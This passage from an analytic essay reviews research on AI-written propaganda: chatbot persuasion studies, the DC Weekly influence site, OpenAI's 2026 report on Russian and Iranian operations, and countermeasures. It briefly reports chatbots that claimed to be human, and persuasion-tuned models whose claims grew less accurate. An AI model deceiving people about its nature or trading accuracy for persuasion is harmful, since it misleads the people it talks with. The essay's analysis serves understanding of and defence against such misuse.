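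A chatbot can answer objections, which an article can't. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much this matters by having some people read a 200-word message, about the length of a propaganda article in the 2021 experiment, while others talked with the same model. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52 percent more for GPT-4.5. If the same ratios applied to the immigration experiment, a written message would have raised support by 13 or 14 points, about as much as the campaign video. This calculation is rough because it spans two countries and different issues, but it suggests that the chatbots' lead may come largely from the conversation.

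Larger models also make a single message only slightly more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 models in 2024, the most advanced were barely more persuasive than models a tenth their size. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which two of GPT-3's articles had failed to do. A current model should therefore match human propaganda more reliably than GPT-3 did, but its articles may not be much more persuasive. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) similarly reports that the model's articles and chatbots were more persuasive than professional human-written articles in three of 12 comparisons, but not overall.

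Training and instructions can make more difference than model size. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues made chatbots up to 51 percent more persuasive by training them for persuasion and up to 27 percent more persuasive by changing the prompt. The best prompt told the model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. These methods also made the models' claims less accurate, which would matter less to a propagandist than to an honest campaign. The prompt doesn't help every model. Chen, Kalla and Le found that it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

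### Cheaper text in a real campaign

DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Its operators began using AI on about September 20, 2023. In *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after the switch. They could date it because the articles stopped matching other websites word for word. The operators also accidentally published some of the model's notes. One identified the model as GPT-3, and others mentioned instructions to sound cynical about NATO or to favor Republicans.

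After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers used the site's busier earlier months as the baseline, because output had slumped just before the switch and including the slump would have exaggerated the increase. They couldn't rule out that something else inside the operation changed at the same time.

They then tested 20 of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, half from each period, on 880 American adults. Both sets substantially increased agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

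The DC Weekly case is the closest anyone has come to repeating the 2021 experiment on a live campaign, but its baseline is unusual because the site's operators had copied most of their earlier articles, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, a Russian state broadcaster. AI therefore replaced copying and pasting, which was already nearly free, rather than a staff of writers. With AI, the operators could reword a story from Fox News or Russian state media and give it whatever slant they wanted.

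Most of the articles on DC Weekly were there to make the site look real and give cover to more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one story, which accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts. That story may well have had more influence than thousands of rewritten news articles. Goldstein and colleagues expected AI to free up money for building credible-looking sites, but at DC Weekly AI helped build the site itself.

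### Repetition

Goldstein and colleagues' case for repeated exposure draws on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after seeing it several times. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could exploit this effect. They collected false posts about the 2020 US election and COVID-19 that campaigners had repeatedly pasted, and had ChatGPT paraphrase them. They showed 1,200 people the identical copies, the paraphrases, or control posts.

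Neither the paraphrases nor the identical copies significantly increased belief in the claims across the whole sample. The paraphrases did make people think more of the public accepted the broader false story. The copies had no significant effect on this, but the two versions didn't differ significantly. The copies, but not the paraphrases, made people less willing to share the posts. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the paraphrases increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats.

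The claims tested were famous and partisan, and most participants already doubted them. Repetition works best on statements people are unsure about, so it might work better for obscure claims about Syrian oil. Still, in this direct test, AI-assisted repetition mostly failed to change what people believed.

### The cost of reaching people

Repetition also requires an audience. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of persuading one person with a chatbot, including the cost of getting that person to talk to it. They ran ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, and priced recruitment through Prolific, a site where people take surveys for money. For comparison, they estimated the cost of persuading people with YouTube ads that viewers can't skip:

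| Method | Cost per person persuaded | People it might persuade |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ads | $100 | 21,000 in a month |
| Chatbot, Meta ads without payment | $74 | n/a |
| Chatbot, Meta ads offering $1 | $53 | 57,000 if 130 million adults saw the ad |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $48 | 5,500 if every US user took part |

In the Meta campaign without payment, each conversation cost $3.68, including about five cents for the AI. If the AI had been free, the campaign would have cost only about 1 percent less.

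The chatbots' lower cost depends on lopsided assumptions. The researchers assumed that chatbots would work as well in real life as in a survey, but that video ads would be only 1 percent as effective as in a survey, the lowest guess among the 12 experts they consulted. The median guess was 14 percent, which would reduce the cost of the YouTube ads to about $7 per person persuaded, far below any of the chatbot figures.

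These prices don't apply directly to publishing articles, which doesn't require talking anyone into a conversation. But the experts' guesses suggest that survey results may overstate persuasion in the real world. If GPT-3's articles were also 14 percent as effective outside a survey, the 19-point rise in agreement would shrink to less than 3 points.

### The campaigns of 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) covers a Russian and an Iranian influence operation whose operators used ChatGPT. The two operations found readers in different ways.

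The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US–Iran conflict to real publications, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write to editors and produce batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

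Those comments were the kind of cheap, plentiful text that people had worried about, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed them. The articles had a better chance because they had access to the audiences of real outlets, although an outlet's follower count doesn't show how many people read the articles, let alone believed them.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organization called the Social Research Center. It recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and who wrote much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. Huo (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators also used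 the chatbot to update their bosses.

OpenAI concluded that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age," and that AI made some of the work easier. But its evidence comes from people it caught using its own service, so operations that rely more heavily on AI could be running on other companies' models.

### Elections and fake recordings

Goldstein had cautioned that AI propaganda might do little to change which candidate a voter prefers. Tomz told Stanford HAI that even small effects can matter, because narrow margins often decide elections. By the estimates for Meta ads, 57,000 of 130 million adults would be persuaded, or 0.04 percent. Spread across the United States, they would change almost no election results, but that many people in one evenly divided state could decide the outcome. However, they would have changed their minds about a policy, not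 a candidate. A foreign government would also have to guess which state would be close and reach the right voters there.

Tomz is more worried about deepfakes than about text. Deepfakes are AI-made audio or video that falsely shows a person saying or doing something, and he thinks they are probably more persuasive and more likely to go viral. "I'm extremely worried about what's coming up with video and audio," he said.

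In early tests of AI voices reported in the *GPT-4o System Card*, spoken conversations with the model changed opinions only 65 percent as much as conversations with a person, and almost none of the effect remained a week later. But a forged recording is different from a voice that argues for a policy, because people may take the recording as evidence that something happened. The Russian operation's fake documents and scripted recordings are closer to what Tomz fears.

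### Doubts about propaganda's power

Stafford doubts that propaganda changes many minds, whoever writes it. He cites Hugo Mercier, who studies how people decide whom to trust and argues that historical accounts wildly exaggerate propaganda's power. Propaganda can encourage people to say what they already believe, help them coordinate, and signal what a government will accept, but Mercier sees no good evidence that it persuades anyone.

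The 2021 experiment counts against the strongest version of that view, at least for obscure claims and in the short run. Other experiments show that some persuasion lasts. When Chen and colleagues contacted people five weeks after they had discussed immigration with a chatbot, 57 percent of the original effect remained, compared with 56 percent for a video of a human advocate. AI and human persuasion may therefore fade at about the same rate, which would help the comparison between GPT-3 and the original propaganda hold over time. But these participants had agreed to give an argument their attention, unlike most people who come across propaganda.

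Stafford also questioned whether the effort of writing had ever held propagandists back. In 2024, he bet that the harm from AI would come from false identities, communities and narratives rather than from persuasive text. The invented journalists and research center of 2026 fit that prediction well. He warned that exaggerating the danger could weaken faith in democracy and increase support for censorship. The experiments by Tomz and Weeks give some reason to take this warning seriously, since Democrats trusted an election less after reading that a foreign country had helped the Republican candidate.

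### Countermeasures

If reaching people is the hard part, defenders have good reason to concentrate on it. Goldstein and colleagues recommend research on detecting the fake accounts and other infrastructure that deliver propaganda, because such detection works whether a person or a model wrote the text. Detecting AI text looks less promising, since leading detectors failed to recognize the paraphrased posts that Dash and colleagues tested.

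Searching for fake news sites doesn't always stop an influence operation. After journalists and researchers exposed DC Weekly, the same operation quickly set up similar sites. The Iranian articles appeared in real publications, so such a search would have missed them. Editors could have caught them by checking that their contributors existed.

Goldstein and colleagues also proposed studying labels that tell readers when AI has written something. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) found that such labels don't make a message less persuasive. The chatbots in Chen and colleagues' immigration experiment were about equally persuasive whether they admitted to being AI or claimed to be human.

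A label that named the foreign state behind an article would give readers a different reason to doubt it. Such a label might work better, given how strongly Americans disapproved of foreign interference in the surveys by Tomz and Weeks. But people can disapprove of a source and still believe its claim. Someone would also have to trace the article to that state before labeling it.

Stanford HAI suggests media literacy training as another defense. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that teaching people about AI protects them from manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI or use it often are just as easy to deceive. Checking who runs an unfamiliar news site is a different skill and more relevant here. DC Weekly's journalists were invented, so a reader who looked them up would have had trouble finding them.
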